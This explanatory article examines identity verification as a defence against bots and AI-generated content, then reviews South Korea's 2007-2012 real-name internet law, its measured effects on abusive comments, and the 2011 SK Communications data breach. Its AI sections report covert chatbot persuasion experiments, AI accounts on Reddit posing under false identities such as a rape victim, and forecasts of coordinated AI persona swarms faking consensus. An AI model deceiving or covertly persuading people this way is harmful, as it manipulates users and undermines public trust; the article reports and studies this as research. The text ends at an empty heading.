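# Identity checks as a response to AI-generated content: national ID requirements and South Korea's real-name internet system

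## What an identity check can prove, and why AI revived the idea

Identity verification means checking that an internet user is a particular real person, usually against a government record or an identity document. Banks and tax offices do it routinely. A long-running proposal would extend it to ordinary speech by requiring people to prove who they are before they comment on a news story, join a forum or open a social media account. Such a rule is a real-name system, whether or not readers see the name. South Korea imposed one on its large websites from 2007 until its Constitutional Court struck it down in 2012, and China has one now.

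On most sites, anyone can open another account in a few minutes, however many they already have, and someone whom a moderator has banned can return under another name the same day. AI has made this problem worse, because a bot (an account that software runs wholly or mainly) can now write fluent prose instead of repeating a script that gives it away. Supporters of identity checks argue that if every account belonged to someone with a name and an identity document, there would be fewer bots, and the remaining users would have to answer for what they posted. The strength of this argument depends on what a check establishes. The term "verified account" doesn't specify this, since it means only that the holder has passed some kind of check.

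### Five things a check may establish

A check may establish any of five facts, and proof of one is seldom proof of the rest.

1. The user's legal identity. A woman who shows a website her passport has proved her name. If the website keeps no record of the passports it has seen, she can show the same one tomorrow and open a second account.
2. The user's age. An online wine shop needs to know that its customer is an adult and has no use for the customer's name. Cryptographers have designed credentials that prove age and disclose nothing else, as Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, point out.
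3. That the user is a person. A login that asks for a touch on a security key shows that somebody was probably at the device. It gives no name, and the same finger will do for fifty accounts.
4. That the user holds only one account. Some polling stations manage the equivalent with ink: a stained finger shows that its owner has already voted, and says nothing about who the owner is.
5. That the same user has returned. A password does this much. Readers can follow a pseudonymous blogger for ten years, confident that it is the same blogger, without knowing the name or whether the blogger also writes three rival blogs.

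In 2026, the discussion site Reddit said it would ask suspicious accounts to confirm that a human was behind them. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, the company was considering passkeys (login keys stored on a phone or hardware token), outside biometric services and outside services that check government ID. These options differ in what they can show. A passkey gives some evidence that a person is present. A biometric service that enrols each body only once can also show that the person is not already a member. A government document gives the person's legal identity, which Reddit would rather not learn.

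### Displayed names and traceable pseudonyms

A real-name system can let users post under pseudonyms. A site can check a user's legal identity at registration and then let the user post as "bluewhale77". This is a traceable pseudonym, which hides the user's identity from readers but can be linked to a legal identity by the site or the state. South Korea's rule allowed such pseudonyms.

Displayed real names and traceable pseudonyms expose people to different dangers. A displayed name makes it easier for employers, neighbours and stalkers to reach the writer, but it also gives readers something to judge the writer by. A traceable pseudonym doesn't tell readers who the writer is, so it can improve manners only if the writer fears the site or the police. The link between name and remark is also stored in a database, where officials can ask for it and thieves can copy it. *How malicious AI swarms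 can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) grants that real-identity policies may deter bots but warns that they endanger the dissidents, activists and whistleblowers who need anonymity to speak safely. A pseudonym that the government can trace does little to protect a dissident from that government. Some newer designs, including personhood credentials, aim to give each user a separate, untraceable pseudonym on each site.

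### The Sybil attack and the price of one more account

The abuse that worries the sites most is what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, in which one actor runs many accounts that pass as separate people. The term dates from 2002, when Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether the members of a large network could detect such an attacker without a trusted authority to vouch for anyone. He observed that earlier research on electronic identity had focused mostly on whether an identity persists and whether others can forge it, and less on whether two identities belong to different parties.

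His answer was almost an unqualified no. If nobody vouches for two identities, the only way to prove that they belong to different parties is to have them do something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles in the time that one machine needs for one. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can therefore pass as ρ members, even if everybody takes the test at the same moment. If members take it at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine to pass it any number of times. Letting established members vouch for new ones does not help either, since an attacker who controls enough accepted identities can have them vouch for as many more as it likes.

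Suppose a system can tolerate hostile identities as long as they make up no more than a fraction φ of the total. If each hostile participant uses g identities, the system can tolerate only about φ/g of its participants being hostile. For example, a forum that can withstand 10 percent hostile accounts reaches its limit when about one participant in a thousand runs a hundred of them.

The best theoretical argument for identity checks is that a national register already matches each entry to one person, so a website that relies on it has the central authority that Douceur showed to be necessary. A phone company or the body that assigns internet addresses can also serve as that authority, though Douceur cautioned that a site relying on such an arrangement can lose its protection when somebody changes the arrangement for unrelated reasons.

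In practice, identity checks make extra accounts more expensive but not impossible, because an attacker can buy, borrow or steal somebody else's identity. With $1,000, an attacker can have 100,000 accounts at one cent each, or 100 at ten dollars each. An honest user faces the expense or inconvenience once, while an attacker faces it for every account and again for every replacement after a ban. Adler and colleagues cite a figure of nearly 18 million comments that bots sent to the US Federal Communications Commission in 2017 about its net neutrality rules. At even a dollar per identity, those comments would have cost about $18 million. An attacker keeps acquiring accounts as long as the next one is worth more than it costs, so checks will be weakest against governments and well-funded campaigns, which may easily afford a price that would ruin a spammer.

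### Verified accounts and human authors

Suppose an identity check works perfectly. A living adult proves her name, and the site confirms that she has no other account. She then asks a chatbot for four paragraphs on pension reform and posts them as her own. The check correctly tied the account to a person, but it does not show who or what wrote her posts. Checking her face before every post would not show this either, since she could still paste or retype the chatbot's text.

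Adler and colleagues favour credentials that prove a user is a person, but they accept that a holder could still post misleading AI-generated content from a single verified account, or give an AI agent a verified dating profile to run a scam. If a service doesn't limit how often one credential can open an account, they expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the account to a machine. They claim that credentials would still reduce the scale of deception, because one account has less influence without the support of other accounts that the same person secretly controls.

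A site where people use their real names can still carry a lot of AI-written text, as appears to be the case on LinkedIn. Its members generally post under their own names, beside their employers and job titles. As much as 41 percent of the long posts that users saw there were probably written entirely by AI, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, which used data from a browser extension made by the detection company Pangram. The Decoder, a technology news site, put the corresponding figure at 13 percent for Reddit, where people usually post under screen names. The comparison does not show that real names encourage AI text, because the two sites attract different kinds of writing, LinkedIn names are often unchecked, and people who install an AI detector are not a random sample. Reddit does not treat AI-written posts as an identity problem.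 Its policies do not forbid them, though moderators of individual forums may, according to Slashdot.

A detector of AI text would also miss some fake accounts. Adler and colleagues describe an army of them that only repost what real people have written. A limit of one account per person would stop most of this reposting.

### What AI has changed

Douceur opened his paper with a remark by the media scholar Judith Donath that people can have as many electronic personas "as one has time and energy to create". Language models reduce the time and energy needed, and AI-written text has become more common online. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026. They found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of the pages, and in more than a third of those published since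 the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Much of this text is harmless, however. A company that drafts its product pages with a chatbot, for example, doesn't deceive anyone about who is speaking.

Persuasion is a more serious matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading language models with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. In the political experiments, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an unseen partner, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. It moved them 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a test with real money, talking to the AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence over the control group, compared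 with less than 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. Among participants the researchers questioned again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was undetectable by then.

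The participants in these studies had all agreed to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who had not. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to get used to for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of the chatbots covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered an opening. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation at the end moved a comparison group by 0.36. In votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could not be distinguished from zero. The chatbot had raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it. Users who had more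 of these exchanges were no more persuaded, perhaps because each mention was too brief to have much effect.

This is a reason to doubt the more alarming forecasts, but Velez and colleagues studied the case of a company tampering with its own chatbot, which identity checks on users would not prevent. A fake account on a political forum does not have to wait for a chance to bring up politics, because people there are already arguing about it.

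From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and award a "delta" to a reply that shifts their view. For each post, language models drafted sixteen replies, another model chose one, and a researcher read it before it was posted. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's preliminary write-up, reported deltas for 17 percent of replies based on the post alone and 18 percent of those that also used a profile of the poster, which a model had inferred from past comments. Replies from a version trained on the forum's successful replies earned deltas 9 percent of the time, compared with a human baseline of 3 percent. These rates cover the 478 posts left after excluding deleted ones. The Decoder reported 137 deltas for 1,783 comments in all, or about 8 percent.

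Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The team said no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments, although Reddit's spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts. Members of a forum that rewards changing one's mind may be easier to persuade than most people. A check of legal identity alone would not have stopped the researchers from posting under false biographies, because they were real people with real documents. Under a strict limit of one account per person, they would have needed 34 willing people.

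In a 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues expect the next step to be swarms of AI agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying their tone, adapt to the responses they get, and work across platforms with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of personas. The danger they describe is that people take agreement among apparently independent strangers as evidence, and a swarm can fake that agreement even if no single persona is eloquent. Human labour used to limit such efforts. On Twitter in 2016, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the output of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. It is uncertain how close such swarms are. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of African information networks, finds that the components are already emerging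 but finds no proof that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. It distinguishes these swarms from sets of synthetic personas that humans still largely direct.

AI has also weakened simpler defences. Adler and colleagues note that software can now solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to block automated programs, that virtual phone numbers are easy to acquire in bulk, and that image generators can produce a selfie of a nonexistent person holding a nonexistent driving licence. Sites are also losing the ability to tell people from programs by their behaviour, which makes a check rooted in the offline world look more attractive. Hackenburg and colleagues count authentication and verification systems among the barriers that may keep persuasive AI from reaching its targets. Schroeder and colleagues also want stronger proof of who or what is posting, but they say "proof-of-human" is not a complete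 solution, because millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks carry privacy risks, and attackers can hijack an account after its owner has passed the check. They suggest verifying users periodically while letting them post anonymously.

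## South Korea's real-name law, 2005 to 2012, and its effect on comments

South Korea's real-name system predates concerns about AI-generated content. Its supporters wanted to stop rumours and abuse written by people, which they blamed on anonymity. Because the rule took effect on a fixed date and covered a published list of sites, researchers could compare what Koreans wrote before and after it.

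### From campaign rumours to a general law

Real-name checks began with elections. According to Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), online supporters' clubs helped the winner of the 2002 presidential race by mobilising young voters, but rumours and defamation also spread. The National Assembly responded by requiring internet news sites, during campaign periods, to check the real names of people who posted for or against a party or candidate. According to a later Constitutional Court judgment, *공직선거법 제82조의6 제1항 등 위헌확인 등* (2021), credit-reporting firms and the interior minister managed the verification records and had to give them to the National Election Commission on request. The court also said that verified posts carried a mark, and that a site faced a fine if it failed to delete an unmarked one.

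The election rule was most likely enacted in March 2004 and first applied in 2005, though sources disagree about when it began. *인터넷 실명제에 관한 헌법학적 연구*, a Korean study of the system's constitutionality, dates the amendment that created the rule to 12 March 2004. Cho and Kim say the rule first applied in 2005. Han and Kim (2011), in *인터넷실명제와 우회로의 선택*, a study of how internet users responded to the real-name system, say it was introduced in 2003 and covered the boards of some 800 news sites that year, but they give only the year, which is weaker evidence than an exact date.

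Harassment of private individuals then gave the idea wider support. In June 2005, a passenger on the Seoul subway photographed a young woman who had not cleaned up after her dog, and posted the pictures online. Within days, strangers had identified her, found details of her past and begun asking for information about her parents. She reportedly left university. In *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*, the 2012 judgment that ended the general system, the Constitutional Court of Korea traced the demand for identity checks to a series of incidents around 2005 in which anonymous posters exposed people's identities and abused them.

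On 26 January 2007, the Assembly amended the Network Act (in full, the Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilization and Information Protection) to require large websites to check commenters' identities whether or not an election was under way. Officials called the system "limited identity verification". Han and Kim explain that it was limited because it covered only public boards on large sites and hid the writer's name from readers, though not from the authorities.

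The checks became compulsory on 27 July 2007, along with several other measures listed in *제한적 본인확인제 본격 시행* (2007), a notice in the Korean trade magazine *Seolbi Geonseol*. A website could now block a post for up to 30 days if somebody complained that it was defamatory. A new body would mediate defamation disputes, and the information minister gained wider powers to order the removal of posts sympathetic to North Korea. If comments became milder after July 2007, the identity checks may not have been the only cause.

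### How a comment passed the check

The check relied on the resident registration number (RRN), a 13-digit number that South Korea assigns to its resident citizens. At the time, the first six digits gave the holder's date of birth, and the seventh gave their sex and century of birth. The last was a check digit calculated from the other twelve, which helped websites catch typing errors. But a program could also generate numbers that looked valid, so a website had to compare the number with a real person's record.

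In September 2007, people who wanted to comment on a news story on Daum, a big South Korean portal that combined search, news, email and forums, had to prove who they were. If they had not already done so, Daum asked for their name and resident registration number (RRN) and sent both to an outside verification service, usually a credit bureau, which held such records in order to rate borrowers. The service told Daum whether the name and number matched. If they did, the person could comment under a screen name, which was the only name readers saw.

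A portal had to keep a user's verification record for as long as her comment was up and for six months after it came down. If she deleted the comment on 1 March 2008, the portal could discard the record in September. The portal had to keep the record indefinitely if the comment stayed up. Hackers broke into a database of this kind at SK Communications in 2011.

The law also let a site accept a digital certificate from a government-approved authority, ask a public agency to confirm the user's identity, or check documents by fax or in person. The Constitutional Court found that sites seldom used certificates, faxes or meetings because they were impractical. The credit bureaus could also match a name against a mobile phone or credit card number.

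A match proved that the user knew a name and number that belonged together, but not that they were the user's own. A teenager who typed in his father's details would pass, and the police would later have the father's name. The government's decree required sites to verify users, protect their data and keep the records. The law did not require sites to limit how many accounts one person could verify, though a site could set its own limit.

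Legislators expected the check to work mainly by deterrence. Writers who knew that the site had their names would remember that they could be prosecuted or sued, and victims would know whom to sue. According to Cho and Kim, online libel carried up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, then about $20,000.

### Which sites had to check

The first list contained 35 operators: 16 portals, 14 news sites and five sites for user-made videos and other material. It included Naver and Daum, the newspapers Chosun and Hankyoreh, the broadcaster KBS and the forum site DC Inside. The ministry also notified 1,150 public bodies that they would have to check the identity of people who posted on their boards, as *Seolbi Geonseol* reported.

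For private sites, the duty depended on the average number of daily users. At first the threshold was 300,000 for portals and sites for user-made content, and 200,000 for news sites. In January 2009 the government lowered it to 100,000 for services of every type, and the number of sites quadrupled. TechCrunch, in an article that Poynter (2012) quoted, linked this expansion to the suicide of a national figure, for which people had partly blamed online slander. The Constitutional Court gave these totals:

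| Year | Average daily users that triggered the duty | Sites covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 300,000, or 200,000 for news sites | 35 |
| 2008 | 300,000, or 200,000 for news sites | 37 |
| 2009 | 100,000 | 153 |
| 2010 | 100,000 | 167 |
| 2011 | 100,000 | 146 |

The Korea Communications Commission (KCC), which had taken over from the ministry as regulator, drew up a new list of the sites covered every year. It asked three research agencies to estimate each site's traffic over the last three months of the previous year. Media Today, a news site that later challenged the law, learned on 2 February 2010 that it was on the list and had to start checking users' identities on 1 April. The traffic estimates were rough because nobody had settled whether to count visitors from abroad, or how to count a person who visited several times in a day.

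The KCC could order a listed site to start checking its users, and could fine it up to 30 million won (about $30,000) for ignoring the order. The statute referred to verifying "users", which literally included people who only read a board, but the KCC applied it only to people who posted.

The KCC also exempted blogs, personal homepages, members-only sites and social networks because it considered them places for private communication. Readers therefore had to verify their identity to comment below a newspaper article, but not to post the same comment on Twitter, where anyone in the world could read it. This mattered little in 2007, but by the time the law ended, many Koreans had moved their conversations to social networks.

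### YouTube and other ways round the law

In 2009, after the threshold had fallen, Google refused to apply the checks to YouTube's Korean site. Instead, it turned off uploads and comments for anyone whose country setting was "Korea", which left no posters to verify. Koreans could still post by choosing another country from the menu. Google wrote on its Korean blog that it put freedom of expression first, though it accepted that expression has limits and that courts and governments should set them.

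Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023) calls the country setting a pretext. Open Net is a Korean digital-rights group that grew out of the constitutional case against the law. The author, who testified as an expert in that case, reports that Korean portals complained for years that the law handicapped them against foreign rivals to which their users were moving. Han and Kim describe a smaller exodus, a "cyber exile" movement that began after the mass protests of 2008, when some users moved their email and discussions to foreign services. Few ordinary users joined, because leaving a familiar site meant losing their contacts and reputation there.

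Korean publishers found a more practical way round the law. In April 2010, the technology news site Bloter.net learned that it had to verify its commenters and closed its comment board in protest. Three months later it brought comments back by letting readers log in through Facebook or another social network and displaying what they wrote there beneath the article. By March 2011 about 110 news sites, public bodies and politicians' pages had adopted these "social comments". Han and Kim say this is why the official list shrank from 167 sites to 146.

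In March 2011, the KCC decided not to apply the law to social comments for the time being. It repeated that social networks were private and said it did not want to hold back a new service. Han and Kim doubt that it had much choice, since Facebook and Twitter were unlikely to build an identity check for users in one country, and the KCC could not force them to.

In the summer of 2010, Han and Kim surveyed 683 people who read or wrote about politics online. Opposition to the law was stronger among people who were younger, on the left, more concerned about privacy, or more active in online debate. Respondents' views of the law and of the portals were related to whether they intended to censor themselves, move to a foreign site or switch to a service the law did not cover. The survey measured intentions, and people often stay with a site they have threatened to leave. But if even some of the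 most active writers did leave, a study of comments on verified sites would show a change in tone even if nobody wrote differently.

### First reports: milder replies and fewer posts

On 4 October 2007, ten weeks after the law took effect, the Ministry of Information and Communication announced the results of a study it had commissioned. According to Han and Kim, the study found that malicious comments, especially those with severe swearing, had fallen as a share of all comments, and that the law had not discouraged people from posting.

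In *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구*, Woo, Na and Choi (2010) compared posts and replies on the boards of a well-known community portal before and after the law. After the law, there were fewer posts and replies, writers deleted more of what they had posted, and the posts came from fewer IP addresses. Slander and swearing declined in the replies but not in the posts that started discussions.

When a discussion opened with abuse, people became less likely to reply in kind, but unprovoked abusive replies did not become less common. One explanation is that a commenter about to return an insult has a moment to think about the consequences, while someone who arrives intending to insult has already decided to do it.

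After the law, the boards also had fewer people who wrote more than five posts a day and more who wrote less than one. These occasional writers were more likely to use slander and swear words, so this shift by itself would have made the boards more abusive. Since the level of abuse in posts did not change, writers of each kind may have become slightly less abusive. However, Cho and Kim point out that Woo, Na and Choi used a small sample and observed only ten days on either side of the law's start. Over so short a period, a slow news week could explain a drop in posting as easily as fear of the police could.

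### Two political forums, before and after

Cho and Kim collected much more material, consisting of posts from January 2005 to December 2010 on two discussion forums subject to the law. One was the political board of a leading portal, where people used screen names and wrote just over two million posts in those six years. The other was the forum of a leading newspaper, which had always displayed its users' real names. If the law worked by making people feel identifiable, it should have changed behaviour on the portal and had little effect at the newspaper.

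Cho and Kim counted posts containing any of 34 swear words from a list suggested by the audience research company Nielsen Korea. They compared the 60 days before 27 July 2007 with the 60 days after, and used the same part of 2006, when there was no such law, as a baseline.

| Share of posts with swear words | 2007, before the law | 2007, after the law | 2006, first 60 days | 2006, next 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
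| Portal forum (screen names) | 5.16% | 3.71% | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Newspaper forum (real names) | 4.66% | 4.71% | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the portal, swearing fell by 1.45 percentage points in 2007, after rising by 0.73 points in the same weeks of 2006. If it would otherwise have risen as it did in 2006, the law reduced swearing by about 2.2 points, or roughly a third of the expected level. At the newspaper, swearing barely changed in 2007. Cho and Kim concluded that the law reduced abuse where people used screen names and made no difference where they already used real names.

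The newspaper forum also provides a test of the method. Swearing there fell by 1.71 points in the summer of 2006 for reasons unrelated to any law. The calculation that shows the law improving language on the portal by 2.2 points would also show it worsening language at the newspaper by almost 1.8 points. Nobody thinks the law made newspaper readers ruder, so a forum's language can evidently shift by this much from one summer to the next without any change in the rules. The effect calculated for the portal is only a little larger.

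The two forums were also strikingly similar. After the law took effect, people swore slightly less on the portal, where they used screen names, than at the newspaper, where they used their own names. The newspaper's users did better on a second measure, the use of 52 slanderous expressions, including vulgar nicknames for politicians. By Cho and Kim's figures, the share of portal posts with at least one of these expressions fell from 31 percent before the law to 23 percent after it, although their monthly counts imply that the later figure was nearer 28 percent. The share had risen from 29 to 33 percent in 2006.

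Over six months, the share of portal posts with swear words fell from 5.58 to 3.26 percent. This longer period included the presidential election of December 2007, and monthly posts on the portal rose from about 18,000 to about 44,000. The number of posts with swear words rose from 1,025 to 1,351 a month, but other posts increased much faster. An influx of new users during the election could have lowered the share even without the law.

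### Who stopped swearing?

Cho and Kim's totals suggest that frequent posters accounted for most of the drop in swearing. After the law, the portal had 305 fewer posts with swear words a month, and people who posted more than ten times a month accounted for 188 of them. A small number of very active users wrote most of the forum's posts, so the total would fall a lot if they swore even a little less.

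Cho and Kim also followed individual users, because totals cannot show whether these people had changed their habits or whether rude users had left and politer ones had arrived. If the law had reformed people who swore, a smaller share of them should have sworn again after it took effect than in the previous year. Of the 199 portal users who had sworn in the month before the law took effect in 2007, 31.65 percent swore again in the month after. Of the 378 who had sworn in July 2006, 30.15 percent swore again the following month.

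Their statistical model nevertheless estimates a large effect, with a fall of 30 percentage points among users who posted once a month and an increase among the heaviest users. This is the reverse of the pattern in the totals. The cause seems to be an unsuitable comparison. The model adjusts for how often people posted in 2007 but not in 2006, so it compares the lightest users of 2007 with 2006 users of every kind. With or without a law, people who post once a month have far fewer chances to swear again than people who post every day.

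Without this result, there is no sign that people who swore before the law became less likely to swear again. The decline in the total must have another explanation. Perhaps these people still swore but less often, or fewer people started swearing, or the forum had different users.

Cho and Kim found no lasting loss of participation, because posting rose strongly over six months. But in their data, the portal's daily posts fell from 462 to 388 in the three weeks after the law. Of the people who had posted there in the month before the law, 31 percent posted again in the month after, compared with 37 percent in the same weeks of 2006. At the newspaper, where posters had no anonymity to lose, the rate rose from 43 to 54 percent. These figures are consistent with the law having put off some people who preferred a screen name, though a change in the news might have had the same effect.

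### What changed on 27 July 2007?

Comparisons before and after the real-name law are less informative because a typical portal member was no easier to identify on the day it took effect than the day before. Under pressure from the government, the big portals had been asking new members for their names and RRNs before any statute required it. Cho and Kim note that most large sites already worked this way, and that existing members who had given their RRNs did not have to do anything when the law began.

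The law may still have changed what people believed. It put identity checks in the news, and users who had forgotten the number they once typed into a registration form may have realised that the police could find them. If so, Cho and Kim mostly measured the effect of publicity, which would tend to fade. Introducing checks on a site that had never identified anybody might also have a larger effect than the one they found.

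The start date Cho and Kim use is doubtful. To avoid confusion, the ministry arranged for many sites to begin early. *Seolbi Geonseol* reported that Naver and Daum started on 28 June, and that 27 operators in all were checking users before they had to. Cho and Kim do not name their portal, but if it was one of these two, about half of their 60 days "before the law" came after the checks had begun. The month they used to identify people who swore would also fall almost entirely after that date. This error would make a real effect look smaller.

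The other measures that began on 27 July could have had the opposite effect. Once a site could block a post after a complaint, some abuse would disappear because moderators removed it, not because writers held back. If Cho and Kim's software collected the posts months or years later, it would have missed any that moderators or the writers had since taken down. Woo, Na and Choi found that deletions had increased.

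### The election of April 2012

In December 2011, the KCC announced that it would drop the law because it might harm free speech. The law remained in force for the time being, but some news sites stopped verifying commenters' identities. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) examined 13,219 comments that 5,753 people wrote on political stories at 26 news sites during the two-week campaign for the April 2012 general election. Five of the sites still required identity verification and 21 did not.

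All 26 sites also offered a social login, which let readers comment through a Facebook, Twitter or similar account instead of an account with the news site. The commenter's profile picture then appeared beside the comment and linked to their page. Cho and Kwon could therefore compare the legal check, which let the site and the authorities trace a commenter, with social login, which let other readers, and perhaps friends, recognise them.

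They classed a comment as abusive if it contained any of 651 swear words and insults. Two human readers then checked 300 of the comments that the software had picked out and agreed with it on more than 97 percent of them. The results went against the law:

| Share of comments that were abusive | Identity check required | No identity check | Social login | News site account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
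| People with 1 to 3 comments | 15.4% | 12.6% | 13.0% | 13.1% |
| People with 4 to 9 comments | 20.4% | 14.8% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| People with 10 or more comments | 18.5% | 7.2% | 5.6% | 17.2% |
| Everyone | 18.1% | 11.5% | 10.7% | 17.0% |

Comments were abusive more than one and a half times as often on the sites that checked identity as on the sites that did not. The difference remained when Cho and Kwon matched commenters who had written similar amounts and used the same kind of login. Abuse was less common among people using social login, mainly those who wrote between four and nine comments. Among the most prolific writers, a few people strongly affected the figures. One person with a news site account wrote 32 abusive comments out of 48, while another with a social login wrote 119 comments, none of them abusive. After matching, the difference in this group fell just short of statistical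 significance.

Cho and Kwon suggest that the identity check may have made the comments worse. Typing in a name, RRN, address and phone number takes effort, so readers with mild opinions may not bother. People with strong opinions go ahead, and on a newspaper site with a clear political leaning they are among allies. The figures are compatible with this explanation. On the sites with checks, 71 people wrote nearly half of all the comments, while the most prolific group on the other sites wrote about a fifth.

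It is less certain that the law caused any of this. Cho and Kwon treated the division between the two groups of sites as random, but only five sites kept the checks, and each had its own readers, politics and moderators. The sample also included local and business papers, some of which may have been too small for the law to cover. If the five were the large papers where people argue most fiercely, matching individual commenters would not remove that difference. Cho and Kwon acknowledge that they cannot rule out this kind of bias.

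A similar doubt applies to the social login, because people chose whether to use it. Someone who planned to insult a politician may have preferred not to do so from a personal profile. If polite commenters were more willing to be identified, identifying everyone would not have made the others polite. The newspaper forum that Cho and Kim studied somewhat supports this explanation, since its users swore about as often under their real names as the portal's users did under screen names.

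### The case for the law after five years

By the time the Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2012, the government had little evidence that it worked. A KCC study found that malicious comments had fallen by only 0.9 percent, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Poynter. Even if this meant percentage points, it was smaller than the change in slander that Cho and Kim measured on the portal forum between two halves of an ordinary summer. The court noted that the KCC's own research did not show a significant reduction in defamatory or insulting posts. In *제한적 본인확인제 위헌 결정과 인터넷윤리 법제에서의 시사점*, a commentary on the judgment, the law professor Hwang (2013) observes that officials had assumed from the outset that the checks would work, and that repeated surveys never gave them decisive proof.

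The evidence is too weak to show that the law had no effect. The most favourable reading is that it made people somewhat more careful for a few months, especially when answering an insult, and that some posted less. No study found an improvement that lasted for years. Cho and Kwon's results from 2012 make a lasting improvement unlikely, and they suggest that Koreans may have grown used to the checks by then. A modest early effect that wore off would fit both their findings and those of Cho and Kim.

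These researchers studied rudeness, which they measured mostly with lists of offensive words, and did not look for bots or people with several accounts. Cho and Kim assumed that each screen name on the portal belonged to a different person, because changing one meant cancelling an account and registering again. That was reasonable for a study of rudeness, but it means that one person with thirty accounts would have been counted as thirty people. Woo, Na and Choi's count of internet addresses is more relevant to bots and multiple accounts, but a fall in addresses could mean either that fewer people were posting or that the same people were using fewer computers. The word lists would have missed a propagandist who avoided swearing, and a bot that posted many polite comments would have made a forum look more civil.

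## Stolen identity records and state access to users' names

Because of South Korea's real-name law, large websites held records linking screen names to legal identities. Thieves stole large numbers of such records, and officials also requested them in large numbers.

### The SK Communications breach

In July 2011, hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Korea Times reported at the time that they had used an internet address in China and taken names, usernames, email addresses, phone numbers, passwords and RRNs. The usual figure of 35 million victims is an estimate, equal to about 70 percent of the population according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012*. Nate had 33 million users and Cyworld had 25 million, for a total of 35 million after the company removed overlaps. A spokesman said the company didn't know how many users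 were affected but thought almost all of them were.

SK Communications assured its users that it had encrypted the passwords and RRNs. The RRNs were safe if the company had used a secret key and the hackers did not get it. But if it had only scrambled each number with a standard formula, the hackers could run every possible RRN through the same formula and look for matches. If they knew a person's birth date and sex, only five of the 13 digits were in doubt, which left 100,000 possibilities. Covering everybody born in a century would take about 7 billion attempts, which a computer can do quickly.

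In August 2011, the government said it would scrap the real-name system (Index on Censorship, *South Korea plans to scrap real name system*, 2011).

### Why the company held the numbers

Many commentators blamed the law. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users*, a comment on a law firm's blog, argued that the law had made the breach worse. A Korea IT Times article quoted in Global Voices' *South Korea* argued that the real-name policy had made Korean websites prime targets for hackers. The law did prevent large sites from using one of the best defences against theft, deleting data they no longer needed, because it required them to keep posters' verification records.

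But Korean companies had been collecting RRNs for years before the law required any checks. In March 2006, the National Human Rights Commission of Korea hosted a presentation of survey findings on how organisations used the numbers. Choi, Chung and colleagues, in *A Study on the Using Resident Registration Number and Alternatives for RRN*, say companies collected them habitually and indiscriminately. They worked for the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a government body, so they had some reason to blame companies rather than the law, but their account fits the other evidence. Son, Hwang and colleagues (2011), in *Study on the Management for Personal Identification Numbers*, observed that even small websites demanded RRNs, although the law applied only to large ones. They also listed earlier leaks, including 18.63 million records from the online marketplace Auction and 11.25 million from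 the oil company GS Caltex, both in 2008, when the law applied to neither kind of business.

SK Communications also held RRNs for far more people than the law covered, since many portal members never post and only read the news or send email.

A change in the law in 2012 showed that sites could check identities without collecting RRNs, and the government could have insisted on this in 2007. From 18 August 2012, an amendment to the Network Act barred websites from collecting RRNs for commercial purposes, with a few exceptions (summarised on Google's Korean developer blog). The real-name law remained in force until the Constitutional Court struck it down five days later. Freedom House noted that the ban did not mean the end of real-name checks, because sites could use other methods and some had already begun to.

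SK Communications would therefore probably have held most of the stolen resident registration numbers even without the real-name law. But the law prevented the company from deleting some of them, and it gave the government a reason to tolerate their collection, since its real-name system relied on them.

Websites had until 2014 to destroy the RRNs they already held. Companies that the government had designated to verify identities, including phone companies, could still collect them. The digital-rights group Open Net Korea announced a constitutional complaint against this exception in *The Resident Registration Number, Designed to be Easily Collected and Used* (2014), saying that the exception completed a system for the surveillance of citizens. The ban left fewer places where a thief could find RRNs, but the remaining collections were very large.

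### A number that nobody could change

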